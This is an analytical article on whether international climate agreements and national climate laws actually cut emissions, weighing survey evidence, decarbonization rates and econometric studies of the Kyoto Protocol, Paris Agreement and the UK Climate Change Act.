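In its 2025 survey, the OECD tried to find out, among other things, whether governments would have given up. Besides asking about priorities, it asked whether climate policies were stringent, both in reality and in the imagined world without Paris. Each respondent chose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" (scored as 0) to "strongly agree" (100), and the OECD averaged the scores. Government respondents answered for their own countries, and outside experts answered for the world as a whole.

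| Average agreement that climate policies are stringent | 2015 | 2024, with Paris | 2024, imagining no Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government respondents | 46 | 70 | 41 |
| Outside experts | 36 | 52 | 32 |

Both groups think that policies would be much weaker today without the agreement, but they were less sure about its effect on emissions. Respondents also compared Paris with a world in which governments had simply kept the Kyoto Protocol. They generally agreed that Paris was better at raising ambition and tightening policy, but they were slightly less confident that it had sped up emission cuts. This fits the defenders' view fairly well, since they think the agreement changes policy first and emissions later. Still, even these sympathetic respondents were least certain about emissions, the outcome that matters most to the climate.

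Much of the effect in the table comes from the outside experts' pessimism about a world without Paris. They scored policy in 2000 at 21, which implies that it had been tightening by about one point a year before the agreement. Had that continued, the score for 2024 would have been about 45, 7 points below the actual score of 52. But the experts put a world without Paris at 32, lower than in 2015, which raises the agreement's apparent benefit to 20 points. On this view, the agreement mainly stopped governments from losing interest. The experts gave similar answers about whether climate was an international priority. That score rose only from 63 to 65 with Paris, but they thought it would have fallen to 45 without it.

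That is possible, because governments had a pandemic and several wars to deal with after 2015, and a treaty that asks for a new pledge every five years may have kept climate policy on the agenda. But the same experts believe that policies tightened between 2000 and 2015, even though the Copenhagen summit failed in the middle of that period. They may be right that a failure in Paris would have done more damage. The survey can't settle this, because the experts were imagining a decline that didn't happen.

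How the OECD recruited its respondents also matters. It collected the government replies mainly through national delegations, and most of them give the collective position of a ministry or agency. A ministry that helped negotiate the agreement is unlikely to report officially that it made no difference. Of the outside experts, 79% were academics and ten worked for the OECD. The OECD also encouraged invitees to pass the survey on to colleagues, which tends to bring in people who think alike. It acknowledges that it could not check whether respondents were good at this kind of judgment, because nobody can ever score their answers against the truth.

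Officials know things that emissions data cannot reveal, such as whether a minister used the country's NDC to win an argument over a new law. It would have been useful to ask them for such cases, but the survey collected only ratings on this question. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a high score reflects an event the respondent witnessed or general approval of the treaty.

In an experiment described by the OECD, the political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz randomly assigned Americans to read scenarios in which the United States either joined the Paris Agreement or stayed out. Support for climate policies was 14 to 29 percentage points higher among those who read that the country had joined, though only when the commitments came at a moderate cost. Because the assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that membership can affect public opinion, at least for a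 while. But the participants were reacting to imaginary situations and did not have to pay for the policies they supported.

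## The case that technology and growth did the work

A third camp, separate from the targets' sceptics and defenders, thinks emissions growth would have slowed even without the Paris Agreement. Its members point out that solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap, American power companies found gas cheaper than coal, and heavy industry grew more slowly than it had in the 2000s.

In 2025 American power companies switched from gas back to coal, which added more than 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Greentech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025*. China's emissions fell by about 0.5% as coal use declined and industrial output weakened. The IEA found that India's emissions dipped mainly because of an early and strong monsoon, with help from new renewable power. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4%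 fall in fossil emissions for 2026 and attributes it to the growth of solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which reduced oil use.

None of these changes required a new pledge. But a target is supposed to work over decades, and one year's weather or fuel prices can't show whether it does, so the serious dispute is about longer trends.

### Forecasts that were too high

Simon Stiell, head of the UN's climate secretariat, told the 2025 climate summit that without the Paris Agreement the world would still be heading for up to 5°C of warming, and that it was now heading for less than 3°C. Pielke (2025), in *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, replied that the world was never heading for 5°C.

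The highest forecasts assumed that coal use per person would keep rising throughout the century. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that this assumption rested on an untested theory and did not fit how energy use was changing. By 2020, Pielke writes, actual emissions were clearly far below the coal-heavy scenarios. Forecasters then lowered their numbers, and in Pielke's view the UN credited a treaty for a drop that came from correcting a mistake.

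Climate scientists who give policy some of the credit accept much of this argument. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, discusses the best known of the high-emissions scenarios, in which coal use grows fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Researchers chose RCP8.5 as a worst case, from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, but many people later presented it as the most likely future.

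The new scenario that roughly matches current policies leads to about 2.8°C of warming, 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. But the published scenarios without new climate policy average about 3.5°C, only 0.7°C more than the new scenario. So nearly 60% of the apparent progress comes from starting with an extreme forecast. Hausfather and colleagues credit the remaining 0.7°C to policy and technology together, and expect that some of it would have happened without the Paris Agreement as clean energy got cheaper.

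Even the 0.7°C is uncertain. It may be too low, because many of the scenarios in the average date from the late 2010s and already include some of the fall in clean energy prices. It may also be too high, because an average of scenarios is not a forecast, and averaging would not remove any mistake about coal that many modellers shared.

A popular argument for the targets has the same problem. Emissions below past scenarios don't prove that efforts to cut emissions are working, because the scenarios may have been too high. Yet *EnerFuture 2025* (2025), from the energy research firm Enerdata, reports that the world emitted 39 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, well below every scenario the firm had published before Paris, and calls this proof that such efforts are making a difference.

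Forecasters have also seemed to err in the other direction. In 2008 Pielke and two colleagues compared the UN climate panel's scenarios with what had happened between 2000 and 2005. They concluded that the scenarios were far too optimistic about how fast the world economy would decarbonize on its own. But *Dangerous Assumptions Revisited* (2018) repeated the comparison with emissions since 2005 and found that decarbonization was not far behind a scenario that assumes climate policy. The later data also suggest that some of the improvement people credit to Paris began earlier.

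### Whether decarbonization sped up

Pielke prefers to judge the Paris Agreement by observed data rather than by changes in forecasts. *We'll Always Have Paris* (Pielke 2024) compares the eight years before the agreement with the eight years after it. Carbon intensity fell by about 2% a year in both periods. Carbon intensity would have to fall by 8.1% a year to cut emissions 80% by 2050 while the world economy grew 2.5% a year.

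This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found 3.1% a year after 2015, nearly three times their earlier average. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period, because their earlier average goes back to 1960.

The rest seems to come from how the two studies measured economic growth. Both measure output at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. Jiang and colleagues put world output growth at 41% from 2015 to 2024. The yearly growth rates in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which exclude inflation, imply growth of 23% from 2017 to 2024. To reach 41% over the full nine years, output would have had to grow about 7% in both 2016 and 2017, but it grew an average of 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017. At that average rate in those two years, the nine-year total would be about 31%.

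The American figures, which need no currency conversion, show the same discrepancy. The study's numbers imply that the US economy grew 32% in those nine years, while the IMF's growth rates imply about 23%. Inflation may explain most of the difference. Jiang and colleagues took output up to 2022 from a historical dataset and added IMF figures for 2023 and 2024, without saying whether those excluded inflation. World output rose 13% in those two years with inflation and 7% without it.

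With growth of 31% and the study's own emissions figures, carbon intensity fell by about 2.4% a year. That matches the rate the researchers' model had forecast from data up to 2015, so on these figures it did not fall faster than forecast. The largest emissions cut that Paris could have achieved by 2024 shrinks from the 17% calculated earlier to about 11%.

Other sources point to a fall of around 2% a year. Enerdata's *CO2 intensity* gives an average fall of 2.2% a year for 2010–2019 and puts the 2025 level 27% below 2010, which implies a fall of about 1.9% a year since 2019. According to SRM360's *Four charts about global CO2 emissions*, fossil emissions rose 16% from 2006 to 2015 and 9% from 2015 to 2024. The table combines those increases with the IMF's growth rates, including a 2007–2016 average from its *Statistical Appendix* (2025). The results are approximate because the IMF's averages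 cover slightly different years.

| Period and source | Yearly fall in carbon intensity, output at PPP | The same, output at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2015, Jiang and colleagues | 1.1% | |
| 2006–2015, from SRM360 and IMF data | about 1.6% | about 0.7% |
| 2010–2019, Enerdata | 2.2% | |
| 2015–2024, from SRM360 and IMF data | about 2.0% | about 1.7% |
| 2015–2024, Jiang and colleagues | 3.1% | |
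| 2019–2025, from Enerdata data | about 1.9% | |

With GDP measured at PPP, carbon intensity fell only slightly faster after Paris than in the nine years before. Even that difference may be too large, because the earlier figure of 1.6% leaves out the boom year of 2007, and including it would raise the figure to perhaps 1.8%. With GDP measured at market exchange rates, the yearly fall more than doubled. A reader could use the same emissions data to argue that Paris changed almost nothing or that it changed a great deal.

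The two measures differ because they weight countries differently. *Have improvements in carbon intensity stopped?* (Peters, 2018) cites an example from *The Economist* in which a Big Mac in 2017 cost $5.30 in the United States and $2.92 in China at market exchange rates. PPP corrects for such price differences, so China and India count for more of the world economy. From 2008 to 2017, emerging economies grew 3.7 percentage points a year faster than rich ones, so world output grew faster and carbon intensity fell faster at PPP. Since 2018 that growth gap has averaged only about two points, so the two measures now give closer results.

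Neither measure is wrong, but Peters points out that the choice doesn't affect the trend within a single country, and recommends looking at individual countries because governments make policy at that level. Pielke's country figures look better for the Paris Agreement than the world average does. Of the 20 largest emitters, 14 decarbonized faster after the agreement than before it. The other six, including China, produced slightly more of the world's emissions than those 14 did, and their slower decarbonization cancelled out the gains. But the United Arab Emirates improved most and the United States hardly changed, which isn't the pattern one would expect if climate ambition were the main cause. Pielke notes that the comparison can't show why any country's rate changed.

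Pielke is probably right that the world as a whole didn't decarbonize much faster after Paris. With GDP measured at purchasing power parity, the differences between the rates before and after Paris are small compared with the swings from one year to the next. The accounting firm PwC, for example, measured a fall in carbon intensity of 2.5% in 2022 and only 1.02% in 2023 (*2023 marks the slowest decrease in carbon intensity in over a decade*). But an unchanged rate doesn't show that the targets had no effect, since decarbonization might have slowed without them.

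Carbon intensity can fall because a country uses cleaner energy or because it uses less energy for each dollar of output. Enerdata's *Average CO2 emission factor* shows that the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy has fallen by less than 4% since 2010, so most of the improvement came from using less energy per dollar. That suggests efficiency and a shift away from heavy industry have so far mattered more than cheap solar power. But this split understates the role of renewables, because a coal or gas plant turns only 35–45% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, while the statistics treat wind and solar power as having no such losses. Replacing a coal plant with a wind farm therefore lowers a country's measured energy use even if people use just as much electricity, as Enerdata's *Energy intensity* explains.

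### Whether China promised what was already happening

China matters most to this argument because of its size. In 2015 it pledged to cut its carbon intensity to 60–65% below the 2005 level by 2030, and to have its emissions peak around then. *Why Pledge-and-Review Doesn't Work*, an online essay on climate negotiations, argues that this pledge described a change that had already happened. China accounted for 89% of the growth in world coal use between 1990 and 2011, and forecasters assumed that the boom would continue. But Chinese cities had severe smog, and by 2014 the country's coal use had almost stopped growing. On this account, the government wrote the change into its pledge, and analysts who saw emissions fall below their old forecasts credited the pledge.

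Pielke's finding that China decarbonized more slowly after 2015 than before supports the essay, since it suggests the fastest change came before the pledge could have had much effect.

China's pledge required a much larger fall in carbon intensity than Jiang and colleagues' model forecast from past trends. That gap seems to count against technology and growth as the explanation, but officials could have promised to beat the trend without planning to do anything extra for the climate. The model used only China's past emissions, population and output, while officials in Beijing also knew what they planned to do about smog and which industries they expected to shrink.

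The 37% fall that seemed to beat the pledge has the same problem with economic growth. It implies that the Chinese economy grew by 87% in nine years, but the IMF's growth rates give less than 70%. On the IMF's figures, carbon intensity fell by about 30%, more than the 25% the model forecast but less than the 36% China had promised. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, puts the fall from 2005 to 2024 at 48%. Steady progress towards the 2030 target would have meant a fall of 50–55% by then.

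China delivered somewhat less than it pledged, so the pledge was probably not just a forecast, or at least not an accurate one. Missing the pace had no obvious consequences. The essay is more persuasive about motives. A government that closes coal plants to reduce air pollution will cut some carbon dioxide whether or not it has a climate target, and it may stop closing them once the air is clean enough.

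More recently, China's industrial plans have done much to limit emissions. The country's carbon intensity fell 5% in 2025, which Enerdata attributes to rapid growth in solar and wind generation and to a shift in industry towards high-tech products.

### Who made solar power cheap

Defenders of the targets reply that policy made the technology cheap. If governments subsidized solar panels because of climate targets, the targets deserve some of the credit for the emissions cuts that cheap panels later brought.

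Hausfather and colleagues, drawing on Greg Nemet's book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, trace the history of solar power through several countries. Bell Labs, an American research company, did formative work in the 1950s, and the US government paid for more research in the 1970s. Subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s and 2000s then created a market for panels that were still too expensive to compete. Enormous Chinese investment, for customers at home and abroad, helped bring prices down sharply.

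The subsidies worked by giving manufacturers customers before their products could compete on price. A German law of 2000, for example, guaranteed owners of solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. With that guarantee, homeowners and farmers could borrow money to buy panels. Manufacturers could build larger factories, and each panel became cheaper to make. At the lower price, buyers in other countries needed less subsidy or none, so factories grew again.

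Climate targets can't explain why solar development began, because American research came decades before the first target. The US programme of the 1970s was largely a response to the oil crisis. Germany and Japan were already subsidising solar power when governments agreed the Kyoto targets in 1997, so those targets didn't start the subsidies, but they may well have sustained and enlarged them. Limiting global warming was one of the stated purposes of Germany's 2000 law, although German politicians also wanted jobs in a new industry and an alternative to nuclear power.

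China's part looks much more like industrial policy. Kyoto set no limit on Chinese emissions, and Chinese companies built their first big solar factories mainly to sell to Europe. But many of their customers were in countries with targets, especially Germany. So the targets probably contributed more to the demand for panels and Chinese industrial policy more to the supply, and prices would have fallen more slowly with only one of them.

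How much the targets contributed to the fall in price depends on what Germany would have done without a target. Given the other motives, it would probably have subsidized some solar power anyway, but less, and panels would have become cheap later. Even a delay of a few years would have mattered, because companies would have built more coal plants in the meantime.

German households paid for the solar subsidies through their electricity bills, so to the extent that the subsidies were due to a climate target, the target cost those households money. A power company in India that buys solar panels today because they are cheaper than coal bears no such cost. Germany's target may therefore have lowered India's emissions without binding anyone in India, and a researcher who compared countries with and without targets would miss that effect.

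## What the Kyoto Protocol shows about cause and effect

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialized countries and none for the rest, so researchers can compare the two groups. This comparison is harder for the Paris Agreement because nearly every country joined it. Several teams have used Kyoto to estimate what countries would have emitted without their targets. Most conclude that the targets cut emissions by 7–9%, but others find no cut.

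### Why meeting a target proves little

Kyoto was a success if judged only by compliance. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) quotes a UN figure that emissions from 37 countries fell by 22% in the first commitment period, against an average target of 5%.

But much of that fall happened before anyone had a target. Kyoto counted cuts from 1990, and heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed soon afterwards. *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015) estimates that by 2000 the collapse had lowered Poland's annual emissions by 42–63% of their 1989 level. When eastern European governments accepted their Kyoto targets in 1997, they were already emitting far less than the targets allowed, so the targets gave them no reason to cut further.

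Eastern countries could sell their unused allowances, which became known as "hot air". Suppose a western country is 10 million tonnes over its limit and buys allowances for that amount from an eastern country whose steelworks closed in 1991. Both countries then comply with the treaty, although neither has cut emissions because of it.

Withdrawals also make compliance with the protocol look better than it was. Canada was far from meeting its target and left the treaty, so it never had to make up the shortfall. Japan, Russia and the United States did not ratify targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Among the countries that took part, the EU and the UK comfortably beat their targets, while Norway and Switzerland needed Kyoto's trading and offset schemes to meet theirs, according to the Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat (2024), an environmental group. The amendment that set those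 targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, so the EU made its cuts before the treaty obliged it to.

States whose interests already fit a treaty's demands tend to sign it, and states that would have to change their behaviour may stay out, so compliance can be high even if the treaty changes nothing. Researchers call this problem selection. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, describes it, citing a 1996 article by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom.

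Selection also biases a simple comparison of countries with and without Kyoto commitments. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compares average emissions per person in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007. The average rose by 4% in countries with commitments and by 20% in the others. The targets may explain some of that difference, but the second group included China and India, whose economies were growing fast regardless of the treaty.

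### Building a Canada without a target

Almer and Winkler tried to solve this problem with a method called synthetic control, constructing a stand-in for each of 15 Western countries. For each country, they looked for a mixture of places without Kyoto targets whose combined emissions had followed the same path as the country's before it ratified the treaty. They also matched the mixture on features such as income, economic growth and population growth.

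The mixture is a weighted average, with weights that can't be negative and add up to 1. Synthetic Canada consisted mostly of the United States (65%) and Malta (25%). Malta isn't much like Canada, but the mixture followed Canadian emissions closely from 1980 to 2002, with a typical error of 4.5%.

Once a country has ratified, its stand-in shows what it would have emitted without the target. Almer and Winkler set emissions in the year of ratification at 1 and calculated

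effect in year *t* = *E*(*t*) − [*w*₁*E*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*E*₂(*t*) + …]

where *E* is the real country's emissions, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are those of the places in the mixture, and the *w*s are their weights. If Canada had stood at 1.00 and synthetic Canada at 1.07, the target would seem to have saved 7% of a year's emissions. In fact Canada's emissions were 2–3% above those of its stand-in every year from 2003 to 2009, and 3% below in 2010.

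The two paths would differ somewhat even if the target had no effect, so the researchers estimated how large a gap could arise by chance. They repeated the exercise for places without a target, where a target could not have caused any gap, and kept the 19 with the best match before ratification. For each place, they divided the gap after ratification by the error before it. They counted a result as significant only if the ratio for the country with the target was larger than all 19 others, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

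Countries without targets were mostly poorer than countries with targets, and their emissions had been growing faster. Some also hosted projects that countries with targets paid for, so the treaty may have affected their emissions too. Almer and Winkler therefore built a second set of stand-ins from American states, which were rich, industrial and outside the treaty. This second synthetic Canada was 73% Nevada, 17% District of Columbia and 10% Delaware.

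Almer and Winkler found only one significant cut across all 15 countries and up to nine years each. It was a 12% cut in Belgium in 2005, and it appeared only when they used American states for comparison. The result hardly changed when they dated the treaty's effect from 1997 or 2004 instead of from ratification, or when they measured emissions per unit of output. The final version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" that the targets reduced emissions.

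Some of Almer and Winkler's other numbers are hard to believe. In 2010 Norway's emissions exceeded those of its American stand-in by 77% of Norway's level at ratification, a gap that a climate target can't plausibly explain. The stand-ins seem to be at fault. Between 2005 and 2006 Canada went from 5% below its stand-in to 11% above it, and Spain went from 7% above to 26% above. Spain's stand-in was 93% Nevada, where the Mohave power station, a large coal plant, had shut at the end of 2005. Almer and Winkler ran the analysis again without Nevada and Delaware and still found almost no cuts, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on that plant. But the jump shows how easily a single event elsewhere can look like an effect of the treaty, or hide one.

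The test could also miss a modest effect. For 12 of the 15 countries, the stand-in built from other countries had a typical error above 7% before ratification, so a real cut of 7% would often have been hard to detect. Averaging across countries should remove some of that error, and on average the countries emitted slightly more than their stand-ins, which is evidence against a large effect. But this evidence is weaker than 15 independent results would be, because many of the stand-ins relied on the same few places.

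Results for single countries are fragile too. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions*, covered seven countries and found an effect only in Great Britain, but that effect does not appear in the later version.

### The studies that find a cut

Aichele and Felbermayr dealt with selection in another way. They looked for what economists call an instrument, here something that made a country more likely to accept a Kyoto target but didn't directly affect its emissions. Their main choice was membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Countries that join one international body tend to join others, and in the researchers' simplest model, members of the court were 44 percentage points more likely to have a Kyoto commitment. If membership doesn't itself affect emissions, any link between membership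 and lower emissions should come through Kyoto.

Using data from 40 countries that produce over 80% of world emissions, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7%. Court membership predicts Kyoto commitments too weakly to be a reliable instrument by itself, so they also used other instruments, especially past population growth. The estimate could also be distorted by China and India, which stayed out of the court and whose emissions were rising rapidly for unrelated reasons. The researchers adjusted for economic growth, and removing China from the sample lowered the estimate only to 5%, though it also made the estimate less certain.

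Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They matched each country that had a target with one that had none but seemed about equally likely to accept one, judging by growth in its economy, population and emissions. They compared how emissions changed in the two groups and also found a cut of about 7%. Matching only accounts for differences that researchers measure. If voters in one country cared more about the climate than voters in its match, the estimate would include the effect of that concern as well as the effect of the treaty.

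Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, again found a cut of about 7%, using a version of synthetic control that estimates the effect on many countries at once. In an interview, Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun argued that researchers should judge the countries as a group because Kyoto was a collective agreement. Grouping them also makes statistical sense, since a 7% cut that is invisible in any one country may show up in the average. But pooling the countries doesn't settle whether Kyoto had an effect, because *Collective Reciprocity* applies the same kind of method and finds no effect distinguishable from chance.

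The newest estimate, from Nguyen and colleagues, is a cut in emissions of about 9%. They compared countries that had ratified Kyoto with countries that had not yet. But they counted every ratification, including those of Fiji, the Maldives and Afghanistan, which had no targets. So the 9% can't be the effect of having a target, although they describe it that way. They found no clear effect from the second round of targets.

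| Study | Countries and years | Comparison | Effect on domestic emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries, 1997–2007 | Court membership and population growth as instruments | 7% lower |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | 170 countries, 1992–2009 | Matched countries | 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries, 1980–2010 | One stand-in per country | No lasting cut |
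| Maamoun | 153 countries, 1995–2012 | Stand-ins for the whole group | 7% lower |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 197 countries, 1990–2020 | Countries yet to ratify | 9% lower |

### Why they disagree

Almer and Winkler think the earlier studies mistook an old trend for an effect of the treaty. A before-and-after comparison of two groups works only if both would have changed by the same amount without the treaty. Emissions in countries with targets had been roughly flat for years, while emissions elsewhere were rising. Suppose one group's emissions are flat and the other's grow by 3% a year. After five years the second group's emissions are 16% higher, and a researcher who ignores the earlier trend will attribute the whole difference to the treaty.

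They also suspect that the former communist countries explain part of the 7%, and Aichele and Felbermayr's checks support this. When Aichele and Felbermayr left out all eight of these countries, the cut in domestic emissions disappeared. This doesn't prove that Kyoto had no effect in the West, because a sample of 32 countries is small, and removing Germany, Romania, Poland and Slovakia, which had inherited communist-era industry, made no difference. But if a result depends on countries whose targets required no cuts, it is poor evidence that targets work.

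Kyoto's targets applied to emissions in 2008–2012. Aichele and Felbermayr's data stop in 2007, so they could only have picked up cuts that countries made in advance. Almer and Winkler's data stop in 2010, so they may have missed cuts that came late.

Evidence on a single policy helps to narrow the range. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the EU's carbon market saved about 1.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016. That is 3.8% of what the EU would otherwise have emitted, and almost half of the cut its governments had promised under Kyoto. Almer and Winkler's test could have missed a saving that small. The saving may not have been due to Kyoto, because the EU might have set up a carbon market without the treaty. Still, the evidence fits a cut of a few percent in western Europe better than a cut of 7% everywhere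 or no cut at all.

### Emissions that moved abroad

Even a real domestic cut may not help the climate. If a German steelworks closes and German builders buy Chinese steel instead, Germany's emissions fall and China's rise. This is called leakage. Kyoto's targets did nothing to prevent it because they covered only what a country emitted at home.

Aichele and Felbermayr calculated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions, plus the emissions from making its imports, minus the emissions from making its exports. They counted emissions along the whole supply chain, so the total for a car assembled in one country from parts made in three others included emissions from all four.

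One study found that Kyoto commitments left countries' carbon footprints unchanged, while net carbon imports rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic emissions. For example, a country that emits 100 million tonnes at home and has net carbon imports of 20 million tonnes has a footprint of 120 million. If it cuts domestic emissions by 7%, to 93 million tonnes, and its net imports rise from 20% to 34% of domestic emissions, those imports come to about 32 million tonnes. Its footprint is then about 125 million tonnes, slightly larger than before.

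If this is right, countries with targets mostly moved their emissions abroad instead of cutting them, and Aichele and Felbermayr conclude that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on world emissions. But this leakage is much larger than most forecasts. One economic model they cite put leakage at 15% to just over 25% of the domestic cut, though another put it above 100% in one scenario.

China probably accounts for part of the difference. Aichele and Felbermayr date its first year in the World Trade Organization to 2002, the year most countries ratified Kyoto, and Chinese exports then boomed. European shops would have bought more Chinese goods even without a climate treaty. When the researchers dropped China from the sample, they still found a rise of 13 points. But this left Chinese goods in other countries' footprints, so it can't rule out the trade boom as a cause. Their estimate for footprints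 is also imprecise enough to allow for a small cut.

Leakage also affects studies that don't measure it. Suppose two countries each emit 100 million tonnes and only one has a target. If factories that emit 5 million tonnes move from the country with the target to the one without, the first emits 95 million tonnes and the second 105 million. A researcher who compares them sees a gap of 10 million tonnes, although the first country's emissions fell by only 5 million and total emissions haven't changed. Researchers who estimate a country's domestic cut by comparing it with other countries may therefore overstate the cut, and they also miss the change in emissions abroad.

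A company has no reason to move a factory because of a climate target unless the target costs it money. So if Kyoto drove production abroad, this leakage is evidence that its targets did bind, because they must have imposed real costs on someone, even though they did little for the climate.

### What Kyoto did in countries without targets

Kyoto was also designed to affect countries without targets. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a country with a target could pay for a project in a developing country, such as a wind farm, and count the emissions saved towards its own target. Fernando and McWhinnie (2025), in *Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism for Emissions Reduction in Developing Economies*, studied 104 developing countries from 1996 to 2016. The scheme was associated with 9% lower emissions among countries that emitted little, and with 21% higher emissions among those around the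 90th percentile of emissions.

The largest emitters in the developing world were also industrializing quickly, and a comparison with other countries may not fully allow for that, so the pattern does not show that wind farms raised emissions. But it does count against the offset scheme, because the clearest cuts were in countries that had the least to cut. If a project would have gone ahead without foreign money, its credits allowed a rich country to emit more without any additional cut elsewhere.

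The evidence on trade in clean technology is more hopeful. In *International Environmental Agreement and Trade in Environmental Goods*, Tran (2020) studied exports of products such as pollution controls and renewable energy equipment. Tran compared exporter-importer pairs in which the exporter had a Kyoto target with stand-ins built for those pairs. The targets appeared to raise these exports by 29–30% in the published article, revised from an earlier estimate of 31–32%. By contrast, Aichele and Felbermayr found in other work, which Tran cites, that Kyoto commitments reduced exports of manufactured goods by 15–20%.

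Both findings can be true. Countries with targets may have lost some of their dirtier industries while becoming better at making clean equipment. If that equipment then replaced coal plants in countries without targets, emissions fell there too, and a comparison between the two groups would understate what Kyoto achieved. Leakage would make the same comparison overstate it, and none of these studies combines the two effects. Tran's result supports the argument that European targets helped make solar power cheap for everyone, although Tran measured exports, not emissions.

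### Other pollution treaties

Treaties on other pollutants show that an agreement between states can change emissions by much more than Kyoto did. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, used synthetic controls to study three agreements on cross-border air pollution. The agreements covered sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, gases that help form smog. Isaksen found that all three cut emissions well below what the synthetic controls predicted. Researchers had disagreed about these treaties too. According to Aichele and Felbermayr's literature review, one earlier study found that the first sulphur agreement worked and another found no effect.

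Governments had more to gain from those agreements, because sulphur dioxide harms people and forests fairly near the chimney. A country that cleans up its power stations gets much of the benefit itself, whereas it shares the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide with the whole world.

*Collective Reciprocity* offers a closer comparison, with the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Kigali limits hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, and most of its members are also in the Paris Agreement. The same statistical tests that showed no effect from Kyoto or Paris showed a sharp drop in these gases among Kigali's members. The paper attributes the difference to enforcement. Kigali is part of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members can deny benefits to a country that breaks the rules and still keep to the treaty themselves.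 Kyoto's members had no comparable way to punish one country alone. This explanation is plausible, but Kigali's task was also much easier, since companies can replace one family of chemicals far more cheaply than a whole economy can replace coal, oil and gas.

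## What happens when a target becomes national law

Countries can seldom punish one another for missing a climate target, but a government can put the target into its own law. Its ministers then have to answer to parliament, and sometimes to judges. Such a law is meant to protect the target from later governments, which did not make the promise and will bear more of the cost. GSDRC, a research service on governance, explains that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott defined a commitment device as an arrangement that makes a policy difficult and slow to change. *The enduring credibility challenge of long-term global environmental policy* (Sprinz, 2026), a review of the research, treats credibility as one of the field's central themes.

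Few countries have written their net-zero pledges into binding law. According to the OECD, those that have account for only 17.7% of the emissions covered by national net-zero pledges.

### How the UK Climate Change Act works

The UK Climate Change Act of 2008 originally required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Parliament raised this to net zero in 2019. A target so distant would let every government leave the work to the next one, so the Act also requires carbon budgets, which cap the country's total emissions over five-year periods.

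The government has to set each budget about twelve years before it begins. The Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, advises on the level, and ministers then put a figure to Parliament for a vote. Once Parliament approves it, ministers must draw up policies to meet the budget and report on them. The committee checks their progress every year, and the government has to reply. If emissions exceed the budget, ministers must explain how they will make up the excess later.

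The Act doesn't impose fines, but campaigners can take ministers to court. It also lets a government buy foreign credits within limits or borrow a little from the next budget.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, with some help from the recession that began in 2008. It is well on track for the fourth, which covers 2023–2027, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Takeaways from 2026 CCC progress report*. Emissions fell by 1.8% in 2025 and are now roughly 50% below 1990 levels, Carbon Brief reports, citing the Climate Change Committee's latest annual assessment, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

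The Act can't have caused all of that. Emissions were already about a fifth below 1990 levels when Parliament passed it, partly because power companies had switched from coal to gas. Emissions fell by about 1.2% a year before the Act and have fallen by about 2.7% a year since. The faster pace is consistent with the law working, but wind and solar power also got much cheaper after 2008, and European air pollution rules were closing old coal plants.

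Most of the fall in emissions came from cleaning up the power sector, while transport and some other sectors have made far less progress. Government plans still do not address 17% of the cuts Britain needs to meet its 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement, according to Zemo Partnership's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report*. The carbon budgets cover the whole economy, so progress should be more even across sectors if the Act alone were driving emissions down.

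### What 1,092 climate laws achieved

In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) counted 1,092 laws meant to reduce emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, and tested whether a country's carbon intensity fell after it passed another such law. They accounted for permanent differences between countries, worldwide changes such as cheaper solar panels, and income, the business cycle and the weather.

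Each new law lowered carbon intensity by 0.78% during its first three years and by 1.79% after that. To estimate what a country would have emitted with no climate laws, the researchers in effect calculated

emissions without laws = actual emissions × exp(0.0078 × recent laws + 0.0179 × older laws)

A country that emits 100 million tonnes, with three recent climate laws and six older ones, would have emitted about 114 million without them. Eskander and Fankhauser found that across all countries, such laws cut carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, or about 15%. The total reduction since 1999 was 38 billion tonnes, roughly one year of world emissions, but the laws offset only about a third of the growth in emissions over the period.

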